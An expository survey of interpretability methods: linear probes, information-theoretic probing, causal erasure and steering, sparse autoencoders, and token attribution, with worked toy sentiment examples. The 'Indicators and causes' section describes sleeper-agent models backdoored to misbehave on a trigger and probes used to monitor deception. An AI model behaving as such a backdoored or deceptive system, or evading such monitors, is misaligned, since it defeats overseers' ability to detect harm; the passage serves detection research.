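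Pimentel and colleagues assumed this uniqueness for BERT, a 2018 transformer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of it for standard text-generating transformers. Under mild conditions, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same activation at the last token. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none with matching activations. Given the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2 small, their algorithm reconstructed 20-token prompts exactly. They conclude that missing information does not explain why a probe fails.

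In this sense, the activation at the colon encodes everything that anyone could work out from the review, including whether it has an odd number of vowels. The same is true of a network with random weights, since the proof also covers untrained models. A perfect probe would measure how well the text of film reviews determines their sentiment, and nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend that researchers study how easily information can be extracted.

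Their own experiments show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations should contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. But the estimate was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages and slightly lower in the other six, because the researchers had to train their probes on limited data.

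Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's question by splitting the probe's loss into parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones, $p$. A low loss can come from activations that contain a lot of information or from a probe that has learned the task well, and a researcher who sees only the loss can't tell which.

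Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that selectivity and the baseline comparison of Pimentel and colleagues "highly agree" about which probes are good. Their evidence is weak, since the correlations between the two criteria ranged from 0.09 to 0.16 over more than 10,000 probe settings. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this high because accuracy and cross-entropy correlated about as weakly in the same experiments, but that may only show how noisy all the measures were.

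### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a better account of what a probe measures. They give the example of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's definition, the encrypted messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted ones, but to a reader with limited computing power they are almost worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed classifiers:

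$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big]$$

The second expression is the lowest average loss any classifier in the family can achieve with the activation, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest without it. The result is ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, and the information a linear probe can use if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes. Computation can increase usable information but not mutual information.

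For example, let $a$ be 1 if the adjective in a review is "good" and −1 if it is "bad", and let $b$ be −1 if the review contains "not" and 1 otherwise. The reviewer's opinion is the product $ab$. If all four combinations are equally common, $a$ and $b$ together determine the opinion, but the linear probe with the lowest loss gives every review a 0.5 probability of being positive. The linearly usable information is therefore zero. If a later layer multiplies $a$ and $b$ and adds the product to the residual stream, the linearly usable information rises to one bit. The mutual information stays the same, but the layer has done the multiplication, which a linear probe cannot do.

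This is why comparing layers makes sense even though they may all contain the same information about the text. A rise in a linear probe's score from one layer to the next shows that the model has put the property into a more accessible form. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that an activation can contain a lot of information about a property even when a linear probe can use very little of it.

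What a probe measures also depends on the amount of training data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revised the 2020 argument by measuring how much information a probe can extract after seeing a given number of examples. This amount can be negative. With very few examples, access to BERT's long activations made predictions worse, because the probes fitted accidental patterns in them. With unlimited data, the measure approaches the usable information of Xu and colleagues. Voita and Titov's online code is based on a similar idea, since it gives a better score to properties that a probe can learn early.

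If the result depends on $\mathcal{V}$, researchers have to decide which classifiers to allow. One reason to choose linear probes is that parts of the model can also only read activations linearly. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that attention heads copy information out of the residual stream through linear maps, and that the final step to the logits is linear too. They prove that a feature the model reads out this way must occupy the same part of activation space in every context.

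In one experiment, a small transformer with an MLP as its output step, instead of the usual linear one, was trained on division modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some other training runs, the model learned a linear structure and the probe succeeded.

The theorem covers only features that a linear map can decode, which comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. A transformer's MLPs can also use information in forms that no linear probe would detect, so the model may have access to a property even when a linear probe fails to find it. A linear probe's success shows that the property is available in a form that many of the model's components could read, which is more informative than the success of a large MLP probe.

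### Correlates and task format

A probe can be accurate, selective and simple to describe, and still detect the wrong thing. A probe that detects the word "not" instead of sentiment would pass all of these tests if only negative reviews contained the word, because the word is easy to find and the probe has to memorise very little.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show how easily this can happen. They wanted to know whether Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 40 layers, has separate internal states for three types of reasoning. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (applying rules), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from examples), and αNLI for abduction (finding the best explanation). At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt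 to predict the type of reasoning.

Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32. The result easily passed a significance test, and a plot of the activations showed three clearly separated clusters, so premise 1 has very strong support.

But each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so "deductive" and "from LogiQA" were the same label. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and subject matter, and αNLI questions have two answer options while the others have four. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove from the activations whatever they could predict linearly from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. A new probe on what remained scored about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

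This conclusion is too strong. Each type of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, so removing everything that the benchmark predicts also removes everything that the type of reasoning predicts. A linear probe's accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if Qwen3-14B did encode the three types. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may have removed genuine signal, and they leave a version that removes only the number of options and the response length to future work. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four options, the probe remained almost perfect, so the number of options does not fully explain its accuracy.

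The study does show that the 100% score is not evidence for separate types of reasoning, because a probe that identified only the benchmark would have scored the same. This applies to any study that takes each class from a different dataset. Sahoo and colleagues recommend reporting how well a probe can predict the source of each example, and building benchmarks in which all types of reasoning share one format.

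A better test uses examples that have either the property or its correlate, but not both. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) did this for truth. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In those layers, the probes were probably detecting whether the parts of a statement belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, regardless of any "not". In statements without negation, the parts belong together when the statement is true. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

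One could test the sentiment probe in the same way, with equal numbers of reviews that call a film "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". A probe that detects only "not" or only the adjective will get half of them right. If a linear probe does no better than that at layer 3 but gets nearly all of them right at layer 20, the model has probably combined the negation with the adjective between those layers.

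## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Premise 3 was that the model uses the property when it produces its output. The usual test is to change the information about that property in the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Erasing a direction

The toy probe has weights $w = (2, -1)$, and it gives the activation $h = (0.2, 1.9)$ for "The film was not good" a score of −1.5. To erase what the probe reads, a researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $w$. Barez and colleagues give the formula as

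$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Since $h \cdot w = -1.5$ and $\|w\|^2 = 2^2 + (-1)^2 = 5$, this means subtracting $-0.3 \times (2, -1)$, which leaves (0.8, 1.6). The probe's score is now 2 × 0.8 − 1.6 = 0, so its probability of "positive" is 0.5. The model then computes its remaining layers from the new activation.

The effect on the answer depends on how those layers use the two numbers. Suppose the answer depends on a single weighted sum of them. If the weights are (2, −1), the sum moves from −1.5 to 0, and the model no longer favours "negative". If they are (1, 2), the sum is 0.2 + 2 × 1.9 = 4.0 before the erasure and 0.8 + 2 × 1.6 = 4.0 after it, so the answer stays the same. The probe's weights and accuracy are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the model uses the property.

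A change in the answer is not conclusive either. An output that depends only on the first number would be affected by its rise from 0.2 to 0.8. If that number also carries information about, say, the length of the review, the answer might change for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test what BERT relies on when it predicts words. Projecting out one probe's directions rarely erases a property completely, because a new probe can often find it along other directions. They therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, projects out its directions, and repeats this on what remains until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it predicted the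 right word.

They added two controls. The first erased the same number of random directions, since any large change to an activation can do damage. The second gave the model back the correct labels for the property and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property could account for the damage.

Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The table gives the results in per cent, except for the number of directions.

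| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy | Words correct, property erased | Words correct, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
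| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part of speech is the clearest example of information the model uses. Erasing the 12-class version lowered the model's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while erasing as many random directions lowered it by about 4. The probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but erasing that information did not lower the model's accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative than it looks. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in a BERT activation, and removing that many destroys nearly everything, whichever directions they are.

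In these experiments BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as BERT's training does, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was erased. Erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for erasing random directions. For phrase ends, the drops were 1.5 and 0.4 points. Phrase boundaries may therefore matter slightly when the task is harder, so whether a model uses a property may depend on the task.

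Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of erasure. Six properties are too few to establish this, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a high probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the property.

A model can encode a property it doesn't use, because the property is often present in the input and nothing in training requires the network to discard it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a property, such as the tense of a verb, with models whose task did not. Probes detected the property about equally well in both.

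### Complete and selective interventions

Erasing a property is a good test of whether the model uses it only if the erasure removes the whole property and nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call the first requirement completeness and the second selectivity. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently, to compare a probe's accuracy on two tasks. Canby, Davies and colleagues measured both requirements by applying a second set of probes, trained on separate data, to the activations after the intervention.

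In their experiments BERT had to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The researchers tried to change whether the activation encoded a singular or plural subject without changing what it encoded about the other noun, "keys". For erasing a property with two values, their measure of completeness reduces to

$$c = 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

where $p$ is the second probe's probability of "singular" after the erasure. A perfect erasure gives $p = 0.5$ and $c = 1$. In BERT's last layer, INLP had an average completeness of only 0.33, so the second probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 0.83 on average. Its selectivity was 0.78.

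The AlterRep method uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activation towards the opposite value, so that a singular subject looks plural. Its completeness was 1.00 and its selectivity 0.72. BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time before this intervention and nearly always chose the wrong one after it. This is much stronger evidence that BERT uses the information than a general loss of accuracy would be, because a switch from singular to plural should produce these errors.

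Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does worse because an erased activation corresponds to no real input. The subject of an English sentence can be singular or plural, but it must have a number. The second probes were also not trained on such activations, so part of INLP's low score may come from the test.

The conclusion can also depend on the erasure method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with two methods that remove information more precisely. In two of three cases, INLP did less damage than erasing random directions. By Elazar and colleagues' standard, such a result gives no evidence that the model uses the erased information. Neither of the other methods did less damage than random erasure.

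If erasing a property leaves the output unchanged, the model may still use that property. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may hold the information in a second place or reach the same answer another way. An erasure can also miss the step where the information matters. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets, as in "([{}])". Probes could recover how deeply nested a position was, but erasing the corresponding directions had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one.

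The model probably uses this information to find the matching bracket rather than to predict the answer directly. Interventions inside the attention computation showed that the erased directions help determine where attention goes, even though the model appears to encode the information without using it.

Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding a direction to an activation instead of removing it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) steered six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training. At every size, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly by training step 1,000. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, adding the probe's direction moved the answer no more than adding a random one. In four early snapshots, it moved the answer the wrong way.

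Xun's result is good evidence that a direction suited to reading a property may be useless for controlling it. It is weaker evidence that the models don't use the property, because the test adds only one direction at one layer. In the toy example, adding any multiple of (2, −1) has no effect on an output that depends only on the component along (1, 2), even if sentiment also varies along (1, 2).

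How much a model uses what a probe can decode also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded hierarchical relations between concepts in all four models it examined. In two Llama models, the directions it found also fairly strongly influenced which words the model predicted. In Qwen3 14B, their influence was often weak, although the relations were reasonably easy to decode. Evidence that one model uses what a probe finds is therefore not a reason to assume that another model does.

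### Sparse autoencoders

A probe's direction may combine several kinds of information, only some of which affect the output. To take such a direction apart, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A common version computes

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

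Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active the feature is. Training adjusts the vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the constants to make $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$ small. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity so that most features are zero for any given token.

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (−2, 1) and (1, 2). The activation for "The film was not good" is then

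$$(0.2,\, 1.9) = 0.3 \times (-2,\, 1) + 0.8 \times (1,\, 2)$$

The toy probe's weights have a dot product of −5 with the first direction and 0 with the second, so all of its score of −1.5 comes from the first feature (0.3 × −5). Subtracting that feature leaves (0.8, 1.6), the same result as the projection. Real dictionaries have many more features than the activation has numbers, so the directions overlap and the arithmetic is less simple.

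Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but someone has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four language models mention simple topics such as coffee and chess. Sparse autoencoders did worse than methods that translate activations directly into words from the model's vocabulary, and the researchers attribute this partly to incorrect descriptions of the features. They also found that interventions often made the text so much less coherent that asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. Researchers who change an activation therefore have to check that the model still produces sensible output.

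### The features behind a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to find which parts of a truth probe's direction the model uses. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements on six subjects and their negations, and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe's direction, in layer 20 at the last token of the prompt, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

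The researchers ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways. The probe ranking used $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's. The model ranking used the average size of the gradient

$$\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|, \qquad M = \text{logit(True)} - \text{logit(False)}$$

which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the feature. The top 100 features of the two rankings had only 12 in common. This is far more than the 0.6 one would expect by chance, but it leaves 88 features that the probe ranks highly and the gradient does not.

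The researchers then ablated groups of features by subtracting $\sum f_i d_i$ from the activation. Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating features that ranked highly only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips do not come from a general breakdown.

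The headline comparison of 27% with 6% somewhat exaggerates the difference. On a held-out half of the statements, with 28 features in each group, the figures were 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. Further comparisons used 16 features per group, with results averaged over five random seeds, and also measured how much each ablation changed the probe's score.

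| Ablated features | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The researchers chose the features in the first row by how much they contribute to the probe's score, which depends on how active a feature is as well as on its direction. A feature that points along $w$ but is rarely active contributes almost nothing. Although the selection used no information about the model's answers, these features flipped nearly three times as many answers as those at the top of the probe ranking. Erasing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers.

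The probe's direction therefore affects the model's behaviour, despite the paper's title, but the probe's weights alone did not identify the features responsible. Tiwari and colleagues make this distinction in their discussion. It matters for premise 3, which this probe partly satisfies.

It is less clear that this property is truth. In a separate run on 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Part of the imbalance arises because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but 12% of the "True" answers flipped and only 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. If half of the statements were true, removing information about truth should have moved accuracy towards 50%. The shared features seem to push the model towards answering "True", which they could do without carrying information about which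 statements are true.

The study covers one model, one layer and one task. The autoencoder's reconstructions are imperfect, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original activations (1 means the same direction). When the researchers tried the method on a probe for cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, the reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Ablating features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the original ones, so the researchers could not conclude anything about what that model uses.

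Probes with similar training accuracy can lead to quite different explanations. Tiwari and colleagues also trained ordinary logistic probes with different penalties on large weights, and all of them reached a training accuracy of at least 98%. But the 30 features that mattered most to the unpenalised probe hardly overlapped with the top 30 for the most heavily penalised one.

### When an activation represents a property

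Researchers often say that a model "represents" sentiment or truth, and it isn't obvious how much evidence this requires. In machine learning, people call any activation a representation, but philosophers of cognitive science usually demand more. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

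1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A successful probe is enough to show that a model's activations carry information about a property. To show that the model uses this information, Harding requires an intervention that reduces it, leaves other properties roughly as they were, and makes the output worse "in an expected way". For example, a model that continues "The man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing grammatical number makes the two equally likely, this suggests that the model was using number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the erasure has disturbed the tense, and the change doesn't show whether the model uses number.

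Ideally, the intervention should work against every plausible way later layers could decode the property, not just against one probe. Nobody can test them all, so Harding suggests training several probes and treating the evidence as a matter of degree.

The third criterion concerns the model's mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly labels "The film was not bad" as negative, and its activation is (0.5, 1.5), which the toy probe scores at −0.5. Adding 0.4 × (2, −1) changes the activation to (1.3, 1.1) and the score to 1.5, so it now encodes a favourable review. If the model's answer changes to "positive", its mistake came from misrepresenting the sentiment. If the answer stays "negative", the mistake probably arose elsewhere. Ordinary erasure can't distinguish these cases, because it removes the sentiment information instead of correcting it.

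*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a small network that compares pairs of items. One internal variable tracks whether two faces show the same expression, and the network needs its value to answer correctly. When the variable wrongly has the value for "same", that error helps explain the network's wrong answer.

Not everyone accepts all three criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representing or misrepresenting something does not explain anything on its own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers misrepresentation redundant and adds two requirements for beliefs. The model's beliefs must fit together logically (coherence),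 and the same representation must work across subjects (uniformity). A truth probe that works on geography but fails on sycophantic lying does poorly on uniformity.

The objection about tasks matters for global explanations, because a model that uses sentiment when it labels reviews might not use it when it summarises them. But leaving out the task would only hide this limit.

### Indicators and causes

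Many uses of probes don't require premise 3. A barometer helps people predict storms although it doesn't cause them. Similarly, a probe can detect a behaviour even if nothing it reads causes that behaviour.

Barez and colleagues defend probes on these grounds with an experiment by MacDiarmid and others from 2024. The experiment used "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. The detector's direction was the difference between two average activations:

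$$u = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{“yes”}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{“no”}]$$

The averages came from short exchanges in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. These exchanges contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the score $h \cdot u$ still identified triggered prompts with an AUROC of over 99%.

MacDiarmid and colleagues think this worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many different directions could separate the two groups. The detector is therefore useful for these models, but its direction may have little to do with danger. A harmful tendency that arose by accident in training might change the activations much less.

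*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for monitoring. It may be hard to distinguish features that respond to deception, for instance in a user's story, from mechanisms that make the model deceive. A detector that flags both will still catch the model's own deception, though it will also raise some false alarms. Sharkey and colleagues accept a merely correlated signal if the correlation also holds on the inputs where people will use the probe. They warn that activations have so many dimensions that accidental correlations are a considerable risk, and recommend testing on data that differs from the training set.

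This defence of probes is convincing for detection, but causal evidence still has some value there. If the model's behaviour depends on the property a probe reads, one can't easily occur without the other. A signal that plays no part in the behaviour could disappear after further training while the behaviour stays the same.

Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for early detection and for deciding what to investigate, but not for judging whether a model is safe. An alarm from an accurate probe is a good reason to look more closely, but the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of safety, because a probe can miss information that the model uses.

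## Token attribution and its summaries over many inputs

A probe may detect that a review is negative, but its score doesn't show which words led to that result. Token attribution scores each word, provided the output it explains is a single number, such as the difference between two logits.

The methods are easiest to compare on a model simple enough to write down. Suppose a sentiment model's output is

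$$F = 2\cdot\text{good} - 4\cdot\text{good}\cdot\text{not}$$

Each word stands for 1 if the review contains it and 0 if it doesn't. $F$ is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". It is 2 for "The film was good", −2 for "The film was not good", and 0 for a review that contains "not" without "good".

### Four ways to score the words

The most direct method is deletion. A researcher removes a token, runs the model again and records the difference:

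$$\varphi_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ without } i)$$

Deleting "not" changes $F$ from −2 to 2, so "not" has a score of −4. Deleting "good" changes $F$ to 0 instead, so "good" has a score of −2.

Gradient times input replaces the extra runs with derivatives:

$$\varphi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

In a real model $x_i$ is an embedding, so the score is the dot product of the embedding and its gradient. For the review, the derivative with respect to "good" is $2 - 4\cdot\text{not} = -2$, and with respect to "not" it is $-4\cdot\text{good} = -4$. The scores are the same as for deletion because $F$ is linear in each word when the other is fixed.

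Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated the weakness of gradients on flat stretches with $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the rise. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information and averages the gradient along a straight line to $x$:

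$$\varphi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For text, the suggested baseline is an embedding of zeros. In the review, both words go from 0 to 1 together. The derivative for "good" is $2 - 4\alpha$, which averages 0, and the derivative for "not" is $-4\alpha$, which averages −2.

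Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint cost among several players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the version that uses a baseline. If $F(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present and the others have their baseline values, then for $n$ tokens

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(F(S\cup\{i\}) - F(S)\big)$$

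This is the average effect of adding token $i$ over all possible orders of adding the tokens. The two words that matter here can be added in two orders. If "good" comes first, it adds 2 and "not" then adds −4. If "not" comes first, it adds 0 and "good" then adds −2. The averages are 0 for "good" and −2 for "not".

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Gradient times input | −4 | −2 | −6 |
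| Integrated Gradients | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Shapley values | −2 | 0 | −2 |

All four methods would agree on a model that adds up a contribution from each word. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (2019) proves this for linear models with a zero baseline. The disagreement in the table comes entirely from the interaction between "not" and "good". Deletion and gradient times input assign the full −4 to each word, while the other two methods split it between them.

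Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also differ from each other. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. In practice, the methods differ in how much computation they need. Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient computations. Exact Shapley values need the model's output for every subset of the words, which means 32 texts for a five-word review and over $10^{30}$ for a 100-word review, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

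Many researchers once read attention weights as token scores too. As *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* recounts, Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that these weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what one counts as an explanation. Many newer methods still use attention weights, but few researchers now treat them as an explanation on their own.

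### Completeness, linearity and the baseline

The sums in the table show why many researchers prefer the last two methods. An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \varphi_i(F, x, x') = F(x) - F(x')$$

Here the right-hand side is −2 − 0 = −2.

"Linearity" has two meanings in this literature. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if someone combines two models into $aF_1 + bF_2$, the scores combine in the same way:

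$$\varphi_i(aF_1 + bF_2) = a\,\varphi_i(F_1) + b\,\varphi_i(F_2)$$

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use a condition on models without interactions. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, then a feature's score must depend only on its own function:

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j) \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi_j(F, x, x') = \varphi(f_j, x_j, x_j')$$

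Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are complete and linear in this sense.

These properties still allow a token to have different scores, depending on the baseline. If the baseline is "The film was good" instead of an empty text, only "not" differs between baseline and input, so "not" gets −4 instead of −2. Both scores are correct, but −2 is for the review compared with no review, and −4 is for the review compared with praise.

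Attribution scores also depend on how the method treats absent features. A popular version of Shapley values averages the model's output over the data points that share the features still present, instead of replacing the absent ones with a baseline. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model outputs $y^2$ and ignores $x$, but in the data $x$ is 5 only when $y$ is also 5. Knowing $x$ then reveals $y$, and the method gives each of them a score of 11.25. The method could likewise give the word "Oscar" a high score for a language model that ignored it, if "Oscar" mostly occurred in favourable reviews.

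*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions. It cites Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report the baseline and similar choices along with the scores, which seems to be the minimum needed to compare results across models.

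### Averaging scores over a corpus

To turn token scores into a global summary, one can average a word's score over the set $D_w$ of texts that contain it:

$$\bar\varphi_w = \frac{1}{|D_w|}\sum_{x \in D_w} \varphi_w(x)$$

For the model above, the Shapley value of "good" is 2 in "The film was good" and 0 in "The film was not good". If a corpus contains equal numbers of these two reviews, the average is 1, which is not the Shapley value of "good" in any review.

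The average also depends on the corpus as much as on the model. If a share $p$ of the reviews with "good" negate it, the average is $2(1-p)$. For the same model, this is 1 when half the reviews negate "good" and 1.8 when one in ten does. Averaging deletion scores is even more misleading. They are 2 without "not" and −2 with it, so they average 0 when half the reviews negate "good". The word would appear irrelevant, although deleting it changes the output by 2 in every review.

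Researchers who work on tabular data know this problem well. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) calls it aggregation bias and traces it mainly to interactions between features. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that curves for individual predictions reveal differences that an averaged curve hides. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to divide the inputs into regions where the effect is similar and report each region separately. Two regions are enough for "good", which scores 2 in inputs without "not" and 0 in inputs with it.

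*EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) did something similar for a detector of machine-written text, combining word scores separately for each dialogue act, such as asking a question. In a test that perturbs the highest-scoring words, these summaries fitted individual predictions better than a single summary for the whole corpus in every setting. But someone has to choose the groups, and a wrong choice can still hide an interaction.

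Rare words are a further difficulty. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) examines summaries based on anchors, which are words whose presence nearly settles the prediction whatever the rest of the text says. Let $A^+$ be the number of times a word is an anchor for a class, and $A^-$ the number of times it occurs without being one. Two of the summaries are

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{av}} = \frac{A^+}{A^+ + A^-}, \qquad \mathcal{G}_{\text{sq}} = \sqrt{A^+}$$

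Suppose "soporific" occurs once and is an anchor, "dull" is an anchor in 90 of its 100 occurrences, and "the" is wrongly identified as an anchor in 400 of its 40,000 occurrences. The first summary ranks "soporific" highest, with a score of 1.0 against 0.9 for "dull". The second ranks "the" highest, with a score of 20 against 9.5 for "dull".

Scoring combinations of words avoids some of these problems. Sun computes scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. For the model in the example, one could give 2 to "good" and −4 to the pair "not" and "good". These scores are the same in every review that contains the words, so averaging them loses nothing. However, this method requires many more scores, since a text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, and some interactions involve three or more words.

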